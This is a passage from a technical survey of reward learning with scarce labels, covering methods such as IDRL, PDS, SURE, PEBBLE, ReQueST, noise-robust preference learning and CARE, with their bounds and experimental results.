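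| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, in batches | Which trajectory is better? | at most about κd³/ε² | 1/ε² | about d·log(1/ε) |
| Chen and colleagues | Which answer to the prompt is better? | d·R_max⁷·log\|R\|/ε² | 1/ε² | one per query |

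## Choosing labels by their effect on the policy

Kong and Yang's algorithm finds the correct reward for every state-action pair in the pool, including pairs that no good policy would visit. Suppose the rack has already fallen over in half of the robot arm's recorded moves. The algorithm still has to get the rewards for those moves right, even though knowing which moves are best after a fall hardly improves a good policy, which rarely knocks over the rack.

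A planner favours state-action pairs whose fitted reward is too high, so a method that labels only part of the pool also needs a safe assumption about the rewards of the unlabelled pairs.

### Labels that separate candidate policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can take only four steps through a small grid that contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. More food is always better, so only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot only has to learn how the person rates the apple and the corn, which takes two queries instead of four.

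Their method, information-directed reward learning (IDRL), looks for such queries automatically. It keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions and repeats four steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the distribution and compute a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in value is most uncertain.
3. Make the query that should reduce this uncertainty most.
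4. Update the distribution with the answer.

The difference in value between two candidates depends on w(s), the difference in how often they visit each state s. Suppose the distribution is Gaussian, the rewards of different states are independent, the reward of s has variance v(s), and the label noise has variance u. Labelling s then reduces the variance of the difference in value by:

w(s)² · v(s)² / ( v(s) + u )

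Both routes collect the cherry, so w is zero there, and labeling it would not help the robot choose between them, even if the robot knows nothing about how much the person likes cherries.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of behaviour, and each method could make 20 queries. The table gives the regret of the final policy, which is how far it falls short of a policy trained on the true reward.

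| How the method chose clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most uncertain rating | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, candidates computed once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates computed four times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, candidates computed 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Of these rules, the one closest to Kong and Yang's chooses the clip with the most uncertain rating, and it did no better than choosing at random. IDRL found much better policies, though its fitted reward was not necessarily more accurate overall.

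The table also separates the benefit of choosing queries by their effect on the policy from the benefit of adapting to the answers. In a Gaussian model, the answers don't change the uncertainty, so they affect later queries only through the candidate policies. If the algorithm computes the candidates once at the start, it can send all 20 queries to the expert in one batch. For the swimming robot, choosing queries with these fixed candidates reduced the regret from 11.8 to 7.6, and adapting to the answers reduced it to 2.4. For the four-legged robot, most of the improvement came from adapting.

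IDRL needs much more computation than the simpler rules. For the swimming robot, it ran for about 40 hours, or 20 hours when the candidates were computed only once, while the simpler rules took two to three hours. Lindner and colleagues also built a version with a neural reward model and tested it on eight standard movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons each. This version scored higher than random selection on average but lower on some tasks, including HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged simulated robot learns to run.

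Labels chosen this way are also specific to one environment. If someone moves a wall so that the best route passes the pear, the robot has to query again, whereas it could keep using a reward that was accurate everywhere.

### Which states of a dataset to label

Chaudhari and colleagues study which states to label with rewards in a fixed dataset that has none. An algorithm picks B states to label, sets the reward of every other state to zero, and computes a policy by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. The algorithm doesn't fit a reward function, so a label gives no information about the rewards of other states.

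The paper compares three simple rules for choosing which states to label. Uniform sampling gives every state the same chance, and visitation sampling favours states that appear often in the data. Guided sampling starts like visitation sampling and gradually shifts towards states that lead directly to the state with the highest estimated value. None was best in every environment. In CliffWalk, where the agent crosses a grid without falling off a cliff, labelling 30% of the states, chosen uniformly, gave an average return of −1,275. Sampling the states that the current policy visits gave −93, and the best possible choice gave −84.

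Uniform sampling did best in TwoRooms, where the only reward is at a goal in the second of two connected rooms. With half of the states labelled, it reached an average return of 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.18 for visitation sampling. With 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of states labelled, uniform sampling scored 0.53, 0.72, 0.91 and 0.99. These scores nearly match the chance that a random sample contains at least one of two particular states, which is 0.51, 0.75, 0.91 and 0.99. The two states are probably those from which the agent can step onto the goal. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the result to the rarely visited doorway needing an early label, but labelling the doorway changes nothing because its true reward is zero, the same as the default.

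To find the best possible labels, Chaudhari and colleagues used an evaluator that returns the true value of any policy. Trying every way to choose 25 states out of 50 would take about 126 trillion evaluations. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds the state that improves the policy most, takes 950, and it matched exhaustive search in all six small test environments. This is still a poor way to save labels, since 50 labels would cover every state, but it shows which labels are useful:

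- The first labels mark the goal and other points along the best path.
- When actions can go wrong, labels near that path help the agent get back to it.
- States with large penalties also get labels early.

A few well-chosen labels can be nearly as useful as a full set. In a branching environment where 15% of moves go the wrong way, the best 10% of labels gave a return of 17.1, compared with 17.8 for the best result at any budget in the exhaustive search. Guided sampling reached 8.0 with the same number of labels.

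Penalties are labeled early partly because unlabeled rewards default to zero. A trap with a reward of −100 looks harmless until it is labeled. If the default were low enough, the planner would avoid the trap without a label.

### Pessimistic rewards for unlabelled pairs

*The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* replaces the zero default with a cautious estimate. Its method, Provable Data Sharing (PDS), assumes that rewards are non-negative and linear in known features φ. It fits weights θ̂ to the labels and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

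r̃(s, a) = max{ ⟨φ(s, a), θ̂⟩ − α·σ(s, a), 0 }, where σ(s, a) = √( φ(s, a)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(s, a) )

The matrix Λ is a multiple of the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over the labelled pairs. The coefficient α is large enough that r̃ is very unlikely to exceed the true reward anywhere. If the fit predicts 0.7 for a pair, a penalty of 0.2 gives it a reward of 0.5, and a penalty of 0.9 gives it zero. Unlabelled data help the planner estimate the transitions, but only labels can reduce σ.

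In tests with Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, PDS worked well whether the unlabelled data were good or bad. On a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100, the results were:

| Data with labels | Data without labels | Zero reward | Plain prediction | PDS | True rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random behaviour | Expert behaviour | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |
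| Expert behaviour | Random behaviour | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |

PDS beat training on the true rewards, so its advantage can't come only from more accurate rewards. In some other tests, one of the simpler methods did better than PDS.

### Splitting the loss into data and labels

SURE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses PDS to fit the reward and adds a rule for choosing the labels. They discount a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the horizon. If π̂ is the policy learned from the labels so far and π⋆ is the best policy under the true reward, their main bound is:

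V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ Γ + ( 2α / (1 − γ) ) · √( E_π⋆[ σ(s, a)² ] )

The first term, Γ, is the planning error. It depends on the recorded transitions, and no choice of labels can change it. The second term is the reward uncertainty, averaged over the pairs that π⋆ visits.

The proof splits the loss into the same three parts as Kong and Yang's: the planning error, the reward error along the path of π⋆ and the reward error along the path of π̂. Since r̃ is never above the true reward, it can't overestimate the value of π̂, so the last part is at most zero and the proof drops it. Uncertainty therefore matters only along the path of π⋆. If a plain prediction replaced r̃, errors along the path of π̂ would matter too.

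Dropping that part also makes the bound looser. In the food example, the bound includes the uncertainty about the cherry because the best route collects it. IDRL ignores the cherry because the other route collects it too.

Zhang and colleagues next calculate how much a single label helps. Write z for the labelled pair and z′ for a pair drawn from those that π⋆ visits. A label at z reduces the average of σ² by exactly:

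gain(z) = E_z′[ ( φ(z′)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(z) )² ] / ( 1 + σ(z)² )

Replacing φ(z′) in this expression with the difference between two policies' features gives IDRL's reduction in variance for a linear reward, up to a constant.

The gain is large if the label reveals a lot about the pairs on the best path, even if z is not one of them. Suppose the reward is proportional to a single feature x between 0 and 1, and the best policy visits only pairs with x = 0.2. With the identity as the starting matrix and no labels yet, a label at x = 1 has 13 times the gain of a label at x = 0.2, because noise affects the estimated slope less at a larger x.

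### How SURE chooses

The exact gain requires knowing where π⋆ goes, which the algorithm can't know before it has learned the reward. SURE therefore uses its current policy as a guide. After 64 random labels, it repeats these steps:

1. Fit the pessimistic reward and compute a policy from the whole dataset.
2. Take the recorded transitions with the highest estimated values as targets. In the experiments there were between 5 and 64 of them.
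3. For each unlabelled pair, estimate which features the current policy would encounter from there on. These are the pair's successor features, and their overlap with the targets' features measures how well the pair leads to the targets.
4. Turn these overlaps into probabilities and mix them with the distribution of the dataset, which gets a weight of 10%. Call the result ρ.
5. Label the 64 pairs with the highest scores, where the score is ρ(s, a) · σ(s, a)² / ( 1 + σ(s, a)² ).

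SURE gives a pair a high score if its reward is uncertain and the current policy can get from there to something valuable. This follows Chaudhari and colleagues' finding about paths and recovery, but SURE looks many steps ahead, whereas guided sampling looks only one step ahead.

The score takes less computation than the exact gain but misses some useful labels. In the example with one feature, SURE would choose the pair at x = 1 only if its ρ were more than a thirteenth of the ρ at x = 0.2.

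### How fast the uncertainty falls

For a fixed distribution ν over the recorded pairs, the reward uncertainty falls at a known rate. Let F be the average of σ² under ν, and let r be the number of independent directions among the features that ν covers. Choosing the pair with the largest exact gain reduces F by at least F²/(2r), so 1/F increases by at least 1/(2r) with each label. After B labels, F is therefore at most 2r/B, and the bound becomes:

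V(π⋆) − V(π̂) ≤ Γ + ( 2α / (1 − γ) ) · √( 2κr / B )

The factor κ measures how well ν covers the features that π⋆ uses. It is at least 1, and it is infinite if ν entirely misses any of their directions. Apart from slow growth in α, the second term falls as B^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many labels. This is the usual rate for real-valued rewards with noisy labels. With eight independent features and fewer than 64 labels, the bound is larger than the greatest possible loss.

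This rate does not apply to SURE. The proof measures progress against a fixed ν, while SURE's ρ changes after every batch. A label that removed a lot of uncertainty under the old ρ may have removed little under the new one. The proof also assumes that the algorithm picks one label at a time by exact gain. SURE uses an approximate score and picks 64 pairs at once, so a batch can contain many near-duplicates.

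Zhang and colleagues prove that mixing in the dataset's distribution preserves its coverage. If that distribution has a weight of 10%, κ for ρ is at most ten times κ for the dataset.

### Results

The counts of 12 and 132 labels mentioned earlier come from a test in which the linear assumptions hold exactly. The environment had 48 states, 4 actions, 8 features and 4,096 recorded transitions. SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return achieved with every transition labelled, while uniform sampling needed 132. With 32 states, SURE again needed 12 and uniform sampling needed 36. The exact gain rule needed the same number of labels as SURE in both cases.

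These counts are coarse. All methods started with the same four random labels, and every count Zhang and colleagues report for this test is four plus a power of two, so they probably tested only those budgets. If so, uniform sampling, listed at 132, may have needed anywhere from 69 to 132 labels. SURE's 12 is close to the minimum in any case, because even exact labels have to cover eight independent directions to determine all the weights.

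The other tests used continuous environments with features learned from data. The table gives the percentage of distinct states that each method had to label to reach 95% of the full-label return, averaged over 50 runs.

| Method | Medium maze | Large maze | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SURE | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0.71% |
| IDRL, adapted to a fixed dataset | 0.32% | 0.64% | 6.18% |
| Reachability only | 1.46% | 2.51% | 4.10% |
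| Uncertainty only | 1.96% | 2.79% | 2.49% |
| Guided sampling | 1.74% | 3.28% | 6.64% |
| Uniform sampling | 2.25% | 2.88% | 7.06% |

The percentages look small because the datasets are large. If nearly all recorded states are distinct, 0.15% of the large maze's 4 million transitions is about 6,000 labels, while uniform sampling needs about 115,000. For HalfCheetah, the corresponding counts are about 1,400 and 14,000.

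SURE's score worked better with both reachability and uncertainty than with either alone. Reachability helped more in the mazes and uncertainty helped more in HalfCheetah. SURE's advantage over uniform sampling also depends on the target return. To reach 80% of the full-label return in HalfCheetah, SURE had to label 0.30% of states and uniform sampling 0.36%.

Zhang and colleagues repeated two of the tests with other planners, and uniform sampling still needed 4 to 14 times as many labels as SURE to reach 90%. All these labels came from the simulators' reward functions, so the tests do not show how well SURE works when a person makes labeling mistakes.

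### Adapting to answers or asking everything at once

SURE sends its queries in batches, so the judge must be available throughout, whereas Kong and Yang's method gives the judge a single list. At 64 labels per batch, collecting 6,000 labels takes about 94 rounds, and SURE computes a new policy in each. In the large maze, this took about 20 times as much computation as uniform sampling, but SURE reached 90% of the full-label return with about 30 times fewer labels.

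Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from comparisons while they explore. They found that common selection rules often query behaviour that the current policy no longer shows. Taking all queries from the most recent trajectories improved learning, and the agents did worse when 20% or 50% of the queries came from the whole history. But Heo et al. (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset*, warn that relying only on queries that match the current policy can make the guidance too local and the reward model overfit to early feedback. Their method therefore resets the reward model from time to time.

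The same problem appears in SURE's maze tests. When the existing labels were all in one part of the maze, the reachability score favoured pairs near those labels, even though the most useful new labels were in unexplored areas. The uncertainty factor corrected for this.

Some of the saving is possible even when all the labels are chosen in one batch. Exploration data alone can rule out labels that would not affect any decision, as in Krueger and colleagues' corridor example. IDRL with candidates computed once can rule out more labels, because it also uses prior beliefs about the reward. Neither approach can use the first answers to rule out a bad region.

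### Labels cannot fill gaps in the data

As in Kong and Yang's offline theorem, no choice of labels can make up for transitions missing from the dataset. In SURE's bound, κ is infinite if the dataset misses a feature direction that the best policy uses. The fixed term Γ can be misleading in such cases because Zhang and colleagues calculate it from the largest uncertainty among the recorded pairs, which can be small even when the dataset lacks a crucial action. Their bound therefore assumes that the dataset covers what a good policy would do.

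Reward-free exploration is meant to provide this coverage, but the experiments with SURE did not use it. The maze data came from a planner that steered towards randomly chosen goals, which is fairly similar to reward-free exploration. The HalfCheetah data came from the training history of an agent that learned from the task's reward. The figure of 1,400 labels for SURE therefore excludes the rewards that this agent used while producing the dataset.

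## Exploration before human feedback with neural networks

Before Kong and Yang proved their theorem, researchers had combined label-free exploration with scarce human feedback. They modeled the reward with neural networks, so they gave up the assumption of a small reward class, because the eluder dimension of even a single ReLU unit can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. They also explored without any guarantee of coverage. Their experiments can show whether exploring first saves labels in practice, but not whether the number of labels stays constant as exploration grows.

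### PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, trained simulated robots with preference queries. The robot first explores for 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes, and receives a made-up reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

r(s) = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest recorded state to s. The reward is large when few recorded states are nearby, so maximising it roughly maximises the entropy of the states visited. The method then repeats three steps:

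1. A judge compares pairs of short clips of the robot's behaviour, and the algorithm fits a reward network to all the answers so far.
2. The algorithm uses the new network to relabel every recorded step, including those from the exploration phase.
3. The robot trains on the relabelled record and adds new experience to it.

In PEBBLE's experiment with a two-legged robot, the judge answered 140 queries every 20,000 steps, up to a budget of 1,400. The ten rounds of queries therefore took about 200,000 steps, twenty times as long as the exploration phase. By the later rounds, most of the recorded behavior came from a robot that was already being trained on a learned reward. In this respect, PEBBLE is closer to the methods that use queries during exploration than to Kong and Yang's protocol.

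In the main tests, a program judged the clips and always preferred the one with the higher true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE did as well on three walking and running tasks as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Preference PPO, an earlier method, did worse than PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Robot-arm tasks took more comparisons, with limits of 2,500 to 10,000 for four tasks and up to 50,000 for the other two.

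Lee and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, testing each version on a four-legged robot. Relabelling old experience improved performance considerably, and the exploration phase improved both learning speed and the final result. Exploration also helped Preference PPO on two of the three tasks. Exploration gives the judge better clips, but it also gives the robot a practised policy and more varied experience to train on. The experiment does not separate these effects, so it shows that exploring first helps when labels are limited, but not that it makes each label more informative.

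Choosing pairs that the reward network was uncertain about worked better than choosing at random for the four-legged robot, but made no difference for the two simpler robots. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, also found no benefit from selective querying on an easy task, in which a simulated arm picks up a cube and each query returns a corrective action. The arm reached 100% success with about 13% of the query budget whether it queried at random moments or only when its progress stalled. This test had no exploration phase.

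The PEBBLE researchers also judged the behaviours themselves. They needed 50 queries to teach a one-legged robot a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg, and no behaviour took more than an hour of human time. The small number of queries suggests that these rewards are simple, even though the class of networks used to learn them is complex.

PEBBLE has no coverage guarantee. Maximising entropy can neglect states that are hard to reach, as in the example of the eleventh room, and its exploration phase lasts only ten episodes. PEBBLE can partly make up for this because the robot keeps collecting data after the first labels, unlike the agent in Kong and Yang's protocol.

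### ReQueST and imagined trajectories

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, separate the phases more strictly. Their method, ReQueST, has three stages:

1. The agent acts at random without a judge, and the algorithm trains a model that predicts the next state.
2. The algorithm uses this model to construct imagined trajectories. The judge labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the algorithm refits the reward after each set of answers.
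3. Once labelling ends, a planner chooses actions using the learned model and the learned reward.

To construct a query, the algorithm looks for the trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ·log p(τ). The function J scores how useful the query would be, p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. There are four versions of J, and the algorithm constructs one trajectory for each:

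- Disagreement among four reward networks.
- High predicted reward, to catch bad behaviour that the networks rate as good.
- Low predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe states.
- Distance from the trajectories that the judge has already labelled.

The best-known results come from a task in which the agent must cross a square to reach a goal while avoiding a trap. It starts in the corner far from the trap during training and in the opposite corner during the final test. ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which could query only what the agent did in the training environment, learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

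However, exploration played no part in this result. Reddy and colleagues hard-coded the transitions for this task and set λ to zero, so the algorithm could query any position on the map. In a second test, on recognising handwritten digits, they trained the image generator on all ten digits, while the comparison method could query only five. Both tests show that choosing queries from a complete pool is useful, but in both the researchers supplied the coverage that exploration is supposed to provide.

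In the third test, a car-racing video game, ReQueST did learn its model from random driving. It beat both comparison methods and random sampling from its own model, so some of its advantage came from choosing queries well. Leaving out the low-reward queries reduced performance the most, because the car rarely went off the road in the ordinary data. ReQueST also performed best here when its imagined trajectories were kept realistic, partly because unrealistic ones are hard for a person to judge.

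ReQueST's advantage depended on the test conditions. When training and testing used the same starting corner or the same digits, ReQueST did no better than the methods that queried real behaviour, and sometimes did worse. The judge was a program that made no mistakes, so the tests did not show what happens without a noise margin.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, a 2022 follow-up, reports about a tenth as many instances of unsafe behaviour as reinforcement learning typically requires. The number could be close to zero if people supplied the exploration data by carrying out tasks safely. This would make the two-phase approach usable where random exploration is too dangerous, but the data would cover only what careful people do.

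### Judges who make mistakes

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested PEBBLE with simulated judges that were imperfect in different ways. One gave the wrong answer in a random 10% of comparisons. Another followed the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, so most of its errors were on close comparisons. PEBBLE often did poorly with both, but it did well with judges that called close pairs equal or skipped pairs in which neither clip was any good. On the four-legged robot, it did even better with these judges than with one that always picked the better clip.

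Kong and Yang's bound suggests that random mistakes should not matter this much. A judge who is right 90% of the time has a margin Δ of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for a perfect judge, so 1/Δ² rises by only 56%. Their bound is for labels of single state-action pairs, but the size of the reward class is probably the more important difference. In a small class, a wrong label has little effect because it conflicts with many correct ones, but a large network can fit it too. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds that random mistakes affect easy comparisons as much as hard ones, producing labels that no reward function can explain. The Bradley–Terry–Luce judge avoids this problem but has no margin on close comparisons.

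In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to filter out wrong labels by ignoring an answer if the current reward network gives it a very low probability, and reversing it if the probability is lower still. They also found that, with 30% of labels wrong, PEBBLE's performance dropped sharply when the robot switched from the exploration reward to the learned one. PEBBLE keeps the policy from the exploration phase but discards the value estimates, and new estimates based on a poor early reward can undo what the policy has learned. Cheng and colleagues reduced the drop by training the reward network to predict the exploration reward before the first query. Kong and Yang's protocol avoids this problem because the planner uses only the data from exploration, not the policy.

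*TREND* (2025) uses three reward networks that select reliable labels for one another. With 40% of labels wrong, TREND succeeded about 40% of the time, while PEBBLE failed completely. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that PEBBLE does not estimate how much to trust each judge when several judges differ in reliability.

Most of these filters assume that mistakes are random. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME with mistakes that depend on what the clips show. The table gives RIME's average return over five runs on HalfCheetah.

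| Where the mistakes are | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pairs | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Mostly pairs of similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Pairs the reward network can least tell apart | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |

Mistakes about similar clips did only slightly more damage than random mistakes, probably because similar clips tend to have similar rewards. Mistakes on pairs that the network could not yet tell apart did far more damage. This is a risk for active learning, since PEBBLE deliberately queries such pairs. If the judge also finds them hard to tell apart, querying them raises the share of wrong labels. On a walking task, however, mistakes on such pairs did less damage than random mistakes until 40% of the labels were wrong.

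RIME often failed to beat methods without any filter. In 94% of the HalfCheetah settings with these structured mistakes, it was not consistently the best of four methods, and the figures for the other two tasks were 63% and 56%. Kong and Yang's theorem would not help here either, because it takes the judge's more likely answer as the true reward.

Li and colleagues also used vision-language models, which take images as well as text, as judges. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, was wrong in 46% of comparisons on a pole-balancing task. The agent still learned the task because most of the errors were on nearly identical images. Its return was −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained with the same share of random errors. On a harder task, pushing a football into a goal, even the 72-billion-parameter model was wrong 30% of the time, and no agent learned the task.

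### Correctness labels for language models

A language model that solves maths problems can create its own pool by sampling several answers to each problem. The transitions are known in advance, so the scarce resource is the correct answer to each problem. A program can use the correct answer to score all the sampled answers at once.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* uses 64 problems per training round and samples eight answers to each. If a problem has no label, the most common of its eight answers can stand in for the correct one. Training on these majority answers alone improves the model at first, but then makes it worse because wrong majority answers become more common with every round.

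The paper measures the value of a label by how much it would change the training signal. The algorithm gives each sampled answer a reward of 1 if it matches the answer taken as correct and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts the average of the eight rewards and divides by their standard deviation. Let A be the list of eight results under the correct answer and Ã the list under the majority answer. The value of the label is:

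gap = ‖A − Ã‖

Suppose five of the eight answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 9. If 12 is correct, the gap is zero and a label would change nothing. If 15 is correct, the gap is 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the eight is correct, all the true rewards are zero and the gap is 2.8.

The algorithm cannot compute the gap without the correct answer, so the paper's method, CARE, uses two small classifiers. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the majority answers it rates most likely to be right, which cover 10% of problems for the smallest model and 25% for the larger ones. The second classifier predicts the gap for the remaining problems. CARE requests labels for those with the largest predicted gaps, up to 20% of all problems in the round, and ignores the rest. The table gives average scores on six maths benchmarks for three Qwen3 models, with sizes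 in billions of parameters.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closed 88% of the distance between no labels and full labels for the 8B model and 55% for the 4B model. Much of its advantage comes from discarding unreliable substitutes for labels. Better-chosen labels cannot explain all of it, because CARE also beat the rule that used the true gap. That rule and random choice kept the majority answer for every unlabelled problem, even when that answer was wrong, while CARE dropped more than half of all problems. The other methods improved when they were trained on their labelled problems alone.

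The saving in labels may also be smaller than 80%. Training goes through 17,398 problems twice, so the 20% budget allows about 7,000 queries. Full labelling needs only 17,398 correct answers, because the second pass can reuse those from the first. If CARE rarely queries the same problem twice, it needs up to 40% of the answers that full labelling requires.

CARE matches Kong and Yang's protocol only within a round, where the model samples its answers before the algorithm chooses which labels to request. Across rounds, the pool changes with the policy, and earlier labels train the classifiers that choose later ones. CARE has no separate exploration phase, so exploring first does not explain why it needs fewer labels. Its labels are exact, so the noise margin is as large as it can be. But it lacks the small reward class that Kong and Yang assume. The classifiers learn only when to trust the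 majority answer, because the correct answer to one problem does not determine the answer to another.

The pool also lacks coverage, because it contains only answers that the model already gives. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, requesting the label stops the model from learning the wrong majority answer, but the pool has no correct answer to reinforce.
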